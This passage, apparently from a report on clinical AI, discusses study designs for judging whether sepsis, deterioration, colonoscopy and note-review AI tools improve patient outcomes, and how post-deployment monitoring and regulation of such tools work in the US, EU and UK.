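COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, alerts emergency nurses when it predicts that a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the two years before the alerts went live in December 2022 with 1,152 from the five months after. It reported that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative reduction of 17%.

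Their design is a form of *interrupted time series*, in which researchers model the trend before the tool arrived and project it forward. In the simplest version,

$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\beta_2 D_t+\beta_3(t-t_0)D_t+\varepsilon_t$$

where $Y_t$ is the death rate in month $t$, the tool starts at $t_0$, and $D_t$ is 0 before the start and 1 after it. The tool's effect appears as a sudden jump, $\beta_2$, or a change in slope, $\beta_3$. Boussina and colleagues used a more flexible Bayesian model that also allowed for season, age, illness, COVID-19 and how busy the departments were. Every version assumes that the earlier pattern would have continued without the tool.

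In San Diego, more than half of the estimated effect depends on that assumption. Deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, and a simple comparison of the two periods is compatible with anything from a 2.7-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The other 1.1 points of the estimated 1.9-point reduction come from the model's prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. Some rise was plausible, since the alert period ran from December to April and sepsis patients do worse in winter. But the earlier data covered only two winters, both with large waves of COVID-19, so they are a weak basis for predicting deaths in a normal winter.

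The alerts may also have changed which patients were counted as having sepsis. Patients counted only if staff had ordered a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. The departments recorded 7.2 septic patients a day before the alerts and 7.9 a day afterwards, or about 110 extra patients over the five months. If all of the extra patients were mild cases who would have survived without a sepsis diagnosis, the death rate among the rest was 10.5%, no better than before. However, winter could also explain the increase, and typical severity scores and blood lactate levels were the same in both periods, which is evidence against a large increase in mild cases.

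The reported effect also looks too large for the change in care. In total, 84.6% of patients got antibiotics on time, compared with the 82.8% the model predicted. If timely antibiotics explained the 1.9-point reduction in deaths, they would have had to save the life of nearly every extra patient treated on time, although only about one septic patient in ten dies. Staff may have acted faster in ways this measure doesn't capture, so the alerts could still have saved some lives.

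Boussina and colleagues point to the nurses' responses as a possible mechanism. Antibiotics came about 20 hours sooner when the nurse chose "will notify MD immediately" than when the nurse closed the alert without answering. But they also came 19 hours sooner when the nurse answered that treatment was already under way, which the alert had not prompted. A nurse's answer evidently depends a lot on the patient and the staff, and the same is probably true of a quick confirmation in TREWS.

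Researchers can test a time series by pretending that the tool started on an earlier date and checking that no "effect" appears. They can also check an outcome that the tool shouldn't change, such as deaths from injuries. The best safeguard is to compare with a similar hospital without the tool over the same months. The San Diego study had no such comparison because both emergency departments started using COMPOSER together. Deaths fell significantly at one department but did not change significantly at the other.

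### Adding a comparison group

*Difference in differences* subtracts the change at places without the tool from the change at places with it. In an invented example, reviewers check 1,000 visits per half-year from each of two groups of hospitals, and one group starts using an AI assistant after the second half-year.

| Error rate | First half-year | Second half-year | Third half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
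| Hospitals that get the assistant | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Hospitals that don't | 19% | 18% | 16% |

$$\text{effect}=(15-20)-(16-18)=-3\ \text{points}$$

Errors fell by 5 points in the hospitals that got the assistant and by 2 points in the others, perhaps because of a new national guideline. The estimated effect is the difference, 3 points. Comparing the two groups only in the third half-year would have given 1 point, because the hospitals that got the assistant started out with higher error rates.

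The correction makes the estimate less precise, because chance affects four error rates instead of two. If visits are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a 7.7-point reduction to a 1.7-point increase. The simple before-and-after fall of 5 points would have looked convincing, because its interval runs from a 1.7-point to an 8.3-point reduction.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the assistant both groups would have changed by the same amount. Both groups improved by 1 point before the assistant arrived, which makes this more plausible. If the first group had started at 23%, it would already have been improving 2 points faster per half-year than the other, and only 1 of the 3 points could be attributed to the assistant.

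*Health economic evaluation of a medication safety intervention in elderly care* shows how to check trends before adoption when sites start at different times. The researchers aligned nursing homes by the month each one started the intervention, then plotted harm from medicines in the months before. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* reports a similar check at the University of California San Francisco, where physicians chose when to start using an AI scribe. Before they started, their billing had moved in step with that of other physicians. The check can't rule out that some physicians decided to see more patients in the same month they adopted the scribe.

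Parallel trends before deployment also can't rule out bias from a tool that changes the notes. That change starts on the same day as the tool and only where the tool is used, so the calculation includes it in the estimated effect.

A staggered rollout also loses its comparison group once every site has the tool. In *An AI-Powered Precision Patient Tracking System for Interdepartmental Patient Identification and Recall*, nine hospital departments adopted a tool one after another, and those still waiting served as controls. Every department had it by October 2025, so the researchers could estimate effects only up to September. To learn whether an effect lasts, hospitals need to keep some sites waiting longer, ideally choosing the order at random.

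### Just above and just below an alert threshold

Some tools create a comparison group automatically. The program that Gallo and colleagues studied, the Epic Deterioration Index, scores hospital patients every 15 minutes. At 65, it told the nurse and the doctor to meet and go through a checklist. A patient who peaks at 64.5 is about as ill as one who peaks at 65.5, but only the second triggers an alert. *Regression discontinuity* fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold and measures the gap where they meet:

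$$\tau=\lim_{x\downarrow 65}E[Y\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow 65}E[Y\mid X=x]$$

Here $X$ is a patient's highest score and $Y$ is the outcome. The design is "sharp" if the threshold fully determines who gets the alert and "fuzzy" if it only makes the alert more likely, as *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* explains.

Among about 960 patients with scores within 7 points of the threshold, those just above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team, move to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Death rates differed by 0.4 percentage points, with an interval of about 6 percentage points either way.

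The method assumes that nothing except the alert changes abruptly at a score of 65 and that nobody deliberately moves scores across that threshold. Gallo and colleagues found no unusual clustering of patients on either side and no abrupt change in age or other illnesses. They ran the same analysis on patients whose scores the program had calculated without alerting anyone, and found no significant gap. These checks are much stronger than any available for TREWS or COMPOSER. However, the result weakened when they included patients more than 9 points from the threshold.

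The choice of outcome is less convincing. Staff decide when to call a rapid response team, and a nurse and doctor who have just met about the patient may see less need for one. It's also unclear whether fewer calls and transfers are good for patients. In the American trial of software that analyzes nurses' record-keeping, transfers to intensive care rose and deaths fell.

A regression discontinuity estimates a tool's effect only for patients near the threshold, so it provides little information about the sickest. It also requires the hospital to keep a numerical score for every patient, including those below the threshold. AI Consult returns a colour, so its records wouldn't support this method unless its developers also stored a score.

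### Newer studies, from language models to cardiac arrest

COMPOSER's developers have since added a language model, which reads the clinical notes when the original program is unsure. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, the combined system caught 72.1% of sepsis cases across 2,500 patient encounters, and 52.9% of its alerts were correct. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) then compared alerts in the two emergency departments before and after the change. Clinicians answered 25–30% of alerts with "no infection suspected" before the change and 18–22% after it. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not significant. The conference abstract does not report death rates.

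A smaller share of dismissed alerts could mean better alerts, but the share also depends on the total number of alerts. The abstract reports 2,539 alerts in the first 20 months and 1,978 in the next eight. Those counts would mean that alerts per month nearly doubled and that the number of dismissed alerts rose. The first count may be incomplete, since Boussina and colleagues had reported 235 alerts a month for the early part of that period. This study also had no comparison hospital.

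There are larger studies of AI scribes with comparison groups, but they measure clinicians' work rather than errors. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* announces a multisite study of time and visit numbers, and the San Francisco study measured billing. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports a stronger design, a difference-in-differences analysis in emergency departments, which found no significant effect. The analysis was probably underpowered, because clinicians who later used the tool had so few visits from before it arrived. The researchers put more weight on comparing each clinician's notes with and without the tool, which controls for differences between clinicians but not between the patients for whom they chose to use it.

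One of the largest recent studies to follow patients evaluated DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs and is not a language model. Kim and colleagues analyzed 164,761 admissions to three South Korean hospitals that introduced the tool at different times between 2022 and 2025. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on wards were 21% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 4% to 35%) and deaths in hospital were 15% lower (10% to 21%). Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

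The three hospitals introduced the tool at different times, which should help separate its effect from other changes over time, but the main analysis doesn't adjust for calendar year because the hospitals overlapped only briefly. In February 2024, South Korea's trainee doctors walked out, which disrupted care at the large teaching hospitals and changed where patients went. All three hospitals had the tool by then, so every month without it came before the walkout, while about three-quarters of the months with it came after. When Kim and colleagues compared similar patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still lower with the tool (risk ratio 0.71, interval 0.57 to 0.89), which makes a slow trend a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a sudden change within a year.

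The raw numbers raise further doubts. Cardiac arrests fell from 1.44 to 1.15 per 1,000 admissions, but arrests that ended in death or serious brain damage stayed at about 0.9 per 1,000. Patients in the later period were sicker, though, so the tool might have prevented an increase in these severe cases.

Changes in recording may also have exaggerated the benefit for sepsis. Deaths among patients recorded as having sepsis fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. But the share of admissions recorded as sepsis rose from 4.3% to 5.6%, and sepsis deaths per 1,000 admissions fell by only about an eighth, from 4.2 to 3.7.

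### Does exposure to AI weaken unaided skill?

A tool could also affect the visits in which nobody uses it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres in ACCEPT, the trial of AI-assisted colonoscopy described earlier. The centres introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

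The share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times as high. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change.

This before-and-after study had no control group, and the centres' workload also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The centres performed 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how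 long each examination lasted. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% before the software was introduced. If doctors had lost skill, the tool only partly made up for it. But the same pattern would appear if the new patients had fewer adenomas and the tool helped a little. A difference-in-differences comparison with other Polish centres that had no AI but faced the same suspension could separate the two explanations.

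The endoscopists also had little exposure to AI. They averaged about 39 of the 734 colonoscopies with AI each, plus some during the familiarization period and in screening, and had an average of 28 years of experience. Doctors are unlikely to forget how to recognize an adenoma that quickly, though they might pay less attention once they are used to AI assistance. Some of the fall in detection could be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, since the two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops.

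In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the "first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less at what the tool does and attend to other things. They considered this unsafe only if nobody maintains the unaided skill, and suggested regular work with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own work as hypothesis-generating.

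Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that skill loss may have inflated the benefits of AI in earlier randomized trials, because the same doctors performed the comparison colonoscopies without it. This is possible, but skill loss can't explain the rise in detection in the American veterans' study, because the comparison facilities never had the tool.

### When such a study can support a causal claim

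Of these designs, a regression discontinuity gives the strongest evidence, if the alert is the only thing that changes at the threshold and the outcome isn't a decision by the people who received the alert. Difference in differences can come close when many sites take part and the order in which they get the tool depends on something unrelated to their patients, such as the supplier's installation schedule. Three hospitals are too few, because a single event at one of them can produce the whole result. An interrupted time series at one hospital needs a large, abrupt change and a comparison series from elsewhere.

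Comparing visits in which clinicians used a tool with visits in which they didn't is the weakest design, however carefully researchers emulate a randomized trial. Doctors may open an AI assistant because a case feels wrong, but they rarely record that feeling, so researchers usually can't adjust for it. Every design also needs an outcome that the tool can't change just by changing the notes, which rules out ratings of the notes themselves.

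Pooling studies doesn't remove a shared bias. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies of sepsis alerts and found a 29% lower risk of death, but 30 of the studies were not randomized, and the analysis used their pooled results as the starting point for interpreting the six randomized ones. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 19% lower risk of death. Effects on care are easier to establish than effects on deaths. In a Thai cluster-randomized trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it.

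Bias matters more when the expected effect is small. By the earlier calculation, AI Consult could avoid about 2.5 treatment failures per 1,000 visits at Penda's clinics. In San Diego, the model's forecast of a bad winter alone added 11 avoided deaths per 1,000 septic patients to the estimated benefit. Studies without randomization could plausibly detect a drop of several percentage points in prescribing errors, but an error in the forecast or a change in the mix of patients could easily hide or imitate an effect as small as the one expected in primary care.

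## Monitoring after deployment, on the model of drug safety

Most studies of an AI assistant stop when the researchers have enough data, but the tool stays in use for years while its users, patients and software change. Medicine already has a system for finding the harms of drugs after they go on the market, called *pharmacovigilance*, and some researchers and regulators want an equivalent for AI.

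### How regulators watch medicines

Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before approval, which is too few to reveal rare harms. If none of $n$ patients suffers a particular harm, the true risk $p$ could still be as high as the value that would produce such a clean result one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure is compatible with a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, by the statistical "rule of three". If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 could suffer liver failure. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, very old people and patients with several illnesses, many of whom take the drug once it is on sale.

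Regulators therefore collect reports from anyone who suspects a harm. The UK has run its Yellow Card scheme since 1964, after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a similar database. Reports can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble or how many harms went unreported. Analysts look instead for *disproportionality*, meaning that one kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis described a simple measure of this in 2001, the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR). Here it is with invented numbers:

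| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

$$PRR=\frac{30/1{,}000}{2{,}000/200{,}000}=\frac{3\%}{1\%}=3$$

Evans and colleagues counted a drug-harm pair as a signal if the PRR was at least 2, there were at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance, was at least 4. Drug X meets these criteria easily. But a PRR of 3 doesn't mean that the drug triples the risk of liver injury, and the ratio can change for reasons unrelated to the liver. If a news story about drug X and nausea prompted another 1,000 reports of nausea, liver injury would fall to 1.5% of the drug's reports, the PRR would fall to 1.5, and the signal would disappear.

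A signal is only a reason to look further, preferably in data that include people who took the drug without harm. In 2007 the US Congress told the FDA to build a system for this, now called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. The FDA sends them the same program, and each returns mostly summary counts.

Sentinel's pilot showed why reports alone can mislead. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. In the pilot's records, new users of dabigatran bled no more often than new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had probably stopped reporting it.

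### What carries over to an AI assistant

The FDA already receives reports of problems with medical devices, including software. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports. The reports can't show whether most AI devices rarely fail or people rarely report their failures. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

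Disproportionality analysis is also harder to use. An assistant that suggests diagnoses will attract reports of missed diagnoses, and an infusion pump won't, so comparing the assistant with all other devices would produce a signal even if the assistant worked well. Analysts would need many reports about similar assistants, and those don't exist yet.

An assistant's bad advice may leave no trace. When a patient gets a rash after starting a tablet, doctors can see the rash and suspect the tablet. If an assistant fails to mention a dangerous diagnosis, the clinician sees nothing unusual, and if the patient later gets worse, colleagues will probably question the clinician's judgement before they suspect the software.

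Sentinel can search health records for everyone who took dabigatran because pharmacies bill for it under a code. Billing data have no code for advice from an AI assistant, so a hospital has to store the advice, the software version and whether the advice appeared on the screen. A hospital that does so has an advantage over drug regulators, because it knows exactly how many times the assistant gave advice. In the 2025 rollout at Penda, the logs contained 155,450 responses to clinicians who had AI Consult.

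Unlike a drug, whose formula stays the same from year to year, an AI assistant can change overnight. These changes are hard to track even in a careful study. Agweyu and colleagues describe the model in their randomized trial at Penda as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April. Either the model changed in the first weeks or the article gives the wrong date, and readers can't tell which model was used for the earliest patients. A hospital that pools reports from several versions may blame the current version for a fault the supplier has fixed, or miss a new fault among thousands of older, uneventful visits.

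Clinicians also help cause the harm, since they decide what to do with the advice. In a 2023 analysis of 266 FDA reports on devices that use machine learning, Lyell and colleagues classified 7% of the events as problems with how people used the device. These events were about four times as likely to involve harm as device faults. A clinician who accepted bad advice has a reason to blame the tool or not report the event.

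A tool that works can appear to get worse. In a hypothetical example, a program monitors 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without help. It flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100.

| | Staff ignore the flags | Staff prevent half of the flagged deteriorations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Share of deteriorations that the program flagged | 80% | 67% |
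| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 40% | 20% |

The program is equally good in both columns, but its measured accuracy is lower in the second because staff acted on its warnings and saved 40 patients. If staff prevented every flagged deterioration, both percentages would fall to zero. Retraining the program on these records would make it worse, because the rescued patients would be recorded as never having been in danger.

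This problem is less severe for assistants that comment on a clinician's notes, because a reviewer can read the stored first draft and judge whether the advice was sound without waiting to see what happened to the patient.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning program from Epic, the company that makes their electronic record. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an outside validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

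At the threshold the researchers tested, the program flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The program identified just 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group a warning could have helped most.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the program to their own patients before using it. In 2022 the company revised the program and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data, which suggests the criticism had some merit.

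Incident reports would probably not have revealed the weakness, because staff see nothing unusual when a tool misses a warning. Michigan found it by comparing every score with what happened to the patient. The result of that comparison depends on timing. In 2024 another Michigan team reported that the program ranked septic patients above others 87% of the time when it could use the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 53% before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the apparent accuracy came from records of what doctors already suspected. A hospital that checks its tool only against complete records could therefore conclude that the tool works well even if it gives almost no early warning.

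The program's behaviour also changed when the mix of patients did. In the spring of 2020, as COVID-19 patients filled the wards, the same hospital switched the alerts off because too many were false, although the software had not changed.

### Audits, charts and drift checks

In an audit of sampled outputs, clinicians read a random selection of the assistant's advice each week and judge whether it was sound. The sample must include advice that nobody complained about and visits where the assistant raised no concern, or the clinicians will not catch its omissions.

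The weekly result will bounce around by chance, and a *control chart* helps to tell chance from a real change. Suppose reviewers check 200 pieces of advice a week and have found 4% unsuitable over a long stable period. The usual limits lie three standard errors either side of the average:

$$0.04\pm3\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times0.96}{200}}=0.04\pm0.042$$

The lower limit is below zero, so only the upper one, 8.2%, matters. Seventeen unsuitable pieces of advice in a week (8.5%) would trigger an investigation, while 16 (8.0%) would be within the limit. If the underlying rate stays the same, chance produces a false alarm about once every six years.

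If the true rate doubles to 8%, the chart has a little over a 40% chance of signaling the change each week, so the alarm will usually sound within two or three weeks. But if the rate rises to 5%, the alarm takes about 42 weeks on average. Methods that add up small deviations from week to week detect slow decline sooner, but their rules are more complicated. Larger samples also help, but 200 reviews at five minutes each already take a clinician nearly 17 hours.

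Reviewers can drift too, as they get stricter, tired or used to the tool's style. One safeguard is to mix in cases they rated months ago. If they now rate those cases differently, at least part of the change comes from the reviewers.

The override rate, the share of advice that clinicians reject, is very easy to collect but hard to interpret. A falling rate could mean that the advice has improved, or that clinicians have stopped checking it. The rate is more useful when an audit samples both accepted and rejected advice. In the Kenyan trial, the expert panel judged that officers' responses to most red alerts were unjustified, which the override rate alone would not have shown.

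*Drift* is a change in a tool's performance over time. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure as causes, and notes that user behaviour and new guidelines can also matter. One check for drift is to rerun a fixed set of old cases whenever the software changes. This shows whether the new version gives different answers, but it can't detect a change in the patients because the cases stay the same. Another check is to track inputs and outputs each week, such as patients' ages, the length of notes and the share of red alerts. This shows changes in patients and in how staff write, but not whether the advice has become worse.

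Someone must also be able to act on a monitoring chart. Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical devices and care. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he argued that hospitals should decide before buying a tool who can take it offline. He also doubted that a clinician's brief look at an AI-read X-ray gives much protection unless the hospital audits how often reviewers catch serious mistakes.

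### What Penda monitored

Penda did more monitoring than most clinics could. Before it built the automatic version of AI Consult, its quality team audited 100 random cases from the version that clinicians opened with a button. The team rated 64 responses as outstanding and none as unsafe, Korom and colleagues report. The later review by outside physicians found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. If the true rate had been that high, an audit of 100 cases would have found no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 tries, so the sample size doesn't explain the gap. The two groups must have applied different standards, looked at different kinds of advice, or both. Many of the harms the outside physicians found were omissions, while the examples given for the lowest score on Penda's scale were wrong or unnecessary suggestions.

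During the rollout, any staff member could file a report about a patient who was harmed or nearly harmed. Penda received 12 reports, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients whose clinicians did not. Reviewers compared each case with the alerts in the log.

Two of the patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The software was running in the background and logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. Red alerts recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Early in the rollout, however, red alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them,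 so nobody knows whether the clinician saw the advice.

Korom and colleagues judged that both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. The specific advice in the alerts supports that view. However, nearly half of all visits at the time started with a red alert, so a red alert in a fatal case is weaker evidence than it seems. A fairer test would compare the alerts for patients who died with those for similar patients who recovered.

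The tool failed to catch errors in three other cases: a wrong diagnosis of peptic ulcer in a child, a medicine unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for stomach bacteria that the clinician had overlooked. The reviewers found no case in which the advice created a new risk. If staff had reported every such harm, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1 in 6,900 visits.

Staff almost certainly didn't report everything. The later trial, which followed up nearly every patient, recorded six deaths among 9,691 people. At that rate, about 24 patients would have died within two weeks of the rollout's 39,579 visits, but staff filed reports on only two. Most of the other deaths may have had nothing to do with Penda's care, but staff reports can't confirm this because they depend on staff noticing a problem.

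Penda's main daily indicator was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last alert in at least one category was still red. It covered every visit and needed no reviewers. The rate began at 35–40% for clinicians with and without the tool. After Penda made the alerts more reliable and began coaching, the rate fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for the others. A high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or disagreed with them, and managers had to find out which.

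The indicator has two weaknesses. The tool grades responses to its own advice, so the rate can fall just because clinicians write fuller notes. An average can also hide the clinicians who need the most attention. By the end, the best tenth of clinicians left no visits in red, but the rate among the worst tenth had started to rise again.

Clinicians could also rate each response with a thumbs up or down. They rated 12.5% of responses, and 5.5% of those ratings were negative. The negative share was about 13% in the first two weeks, while Penda was still rewriting the prompts. Thumbs-down ratings are good for finding irritating advice, but clinicians won't mark down bad advice that they don't recognise as bad.

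### Algorithmovigilance and its critics

Peter Embi, a physician and informatics researcher, proposed the term *algorithmovigilance* in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. It means evaluating and monitoring healthcare algorithms, and understanding and preventing their adverse effects, including unequal performance between groups of patients. He argued that people, places and data change, so a single test before release can't establish that an algorithm will stay safe.

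Parts of a monitoring system like the one for drug safety now exist for AI. ECRI, which has collected reports of device problems since 1972, now also collects reports of errors and near misses involving AI. Anyone in healthcare can submit a report, and ECRI investigates and tells them what it found. ECRI says that no central mechanism in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong output or how often that output reaches a patient.

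ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample was small and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, so these figures are weak evidence of how common errors are. The more informative result is that 35% didn't know whether they had encountered a wrong output.

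The American Hospital Association responded to the FDA's questions about monitoring in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association asked the agency not to make monitoring too burdensome, and noted that hospitals differ in infrastructure and staff. The concern is reasonable, because a small rural hospital can't spare a clinician for 17 hours a week and might do without the tool if the rules required that.

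Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues for monitoring only devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and relying on ordinary device safety processes for the rest. Language models that advise on diagnosis and treatment would probably meet both criteria, so this objection to broader monitoring applies mostly to simpler software.

A more basic difficulty is that monitoring usually follows only the people who use the tool. It can reveal a new kind of harm, such as advice to give a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, or show that a tool is getting worse. But showing that patients are better off than they would have been without the tool requires a comparison group. Penda could interpret its left-in-red rate only because half of its clinicians didn't see the alerts, and that comparison is no longer possible once everyone has the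 tool.

This matters because the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That makes sense for rare harms, which only wide use can reveal. It makes much less sense for the benefit, because monitoring would leave it as uncertain as it was at approval. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

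### The rules in December 2026

American law requires the maker of a medical device to tell the FDA within 30 days if it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably contribute to one if it happened again. In urgent cases, the limit is five working days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. Doctors' offices have no such duty, so reporting is voluntary in much of primary care.

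These duties apply only to devices, and many AI assistants are not devices under American law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it doesn't analyse images or signals and lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. A tool like AI Consult, which reads notes and gives a reason for each alert, might well qualify for the exclusion. The exclusion is based on the assumption that clinicians actually review the reasons, which the experiments on automation bias described earlier give grounds to doubt.

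The American Hospital Association wants any new monitoring standards not to apply to excluded software. ECRI, by contrast, warned Congress in April about the lack of mandatory reporting for unregulated products, according to Pennic (2026) in *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency*.

The FDA has not yet set rules on monitoring AI in use. In a request for comment that closed on 1 December 2025, it asked hospitals and companies which measures of real-world performance they track, what triggers a closer look and how they balance expert review against automated checks. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Arnold & Porter's summary of the paper lists repeated benchmark tests, regular clinician review of samples and checks for declining performance among the possible approaches. The FDA also asks in the paper how companies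 should detect changes that a supplier such as OpenAI makes to the model their product uses.

The FDA's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches the paper describes. Current rules require companies to retest a device when they change its design, as Lenz explains, but a generative model's performance can drift without any distinct change. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, attribute this difficulty to FDA rules designed for devices that stay the same.

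*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that more than 500 comments had arrived by the autumn, with widely differing advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the fiscal year that began in October. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help build the framework, and he gave no timetable.

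The European Union regulates a wider range of software. Its device regulation generally covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients, including software that only advises a doctor. Makers must collect data on each device throughout its life and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most such software. Article 72 requires suppliers to systematically gather and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Hospitals must also monitor the systems and tell the supplier about serious incidents.

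The AI Act's duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 August 2028. Until then, only the device regulation applies.

Great Britain tightened its monitoring rules on 16 June 2025. Makers must now have a monitoring plan for each device, look for rising trends in less serious incidents, and report serious ones within the same 15-day and 10-day limits as in the EU. The rules are not specific to AI. Officials at the US FDA and the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, were still working on frameworks that suit generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

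In any country, a general chatbot that a doctor opens on a phone can fall outside medical device rules, because those rules depend on what the maker says the product is for. In Kenya, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The randomized trial's protocol required the team to report every death or hospital admission to the ethics committees and an independent safety board within 48 hours. The trial is now over, and no device rule requires Penda to continue the monitoring.

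## Trial designs for rare harms and changing software

A trial can show that an assistant reduces harm, which monitoring alone can't do. But the trial must be very large because serious harm is rare in primary care, and the software may change before the results are available.

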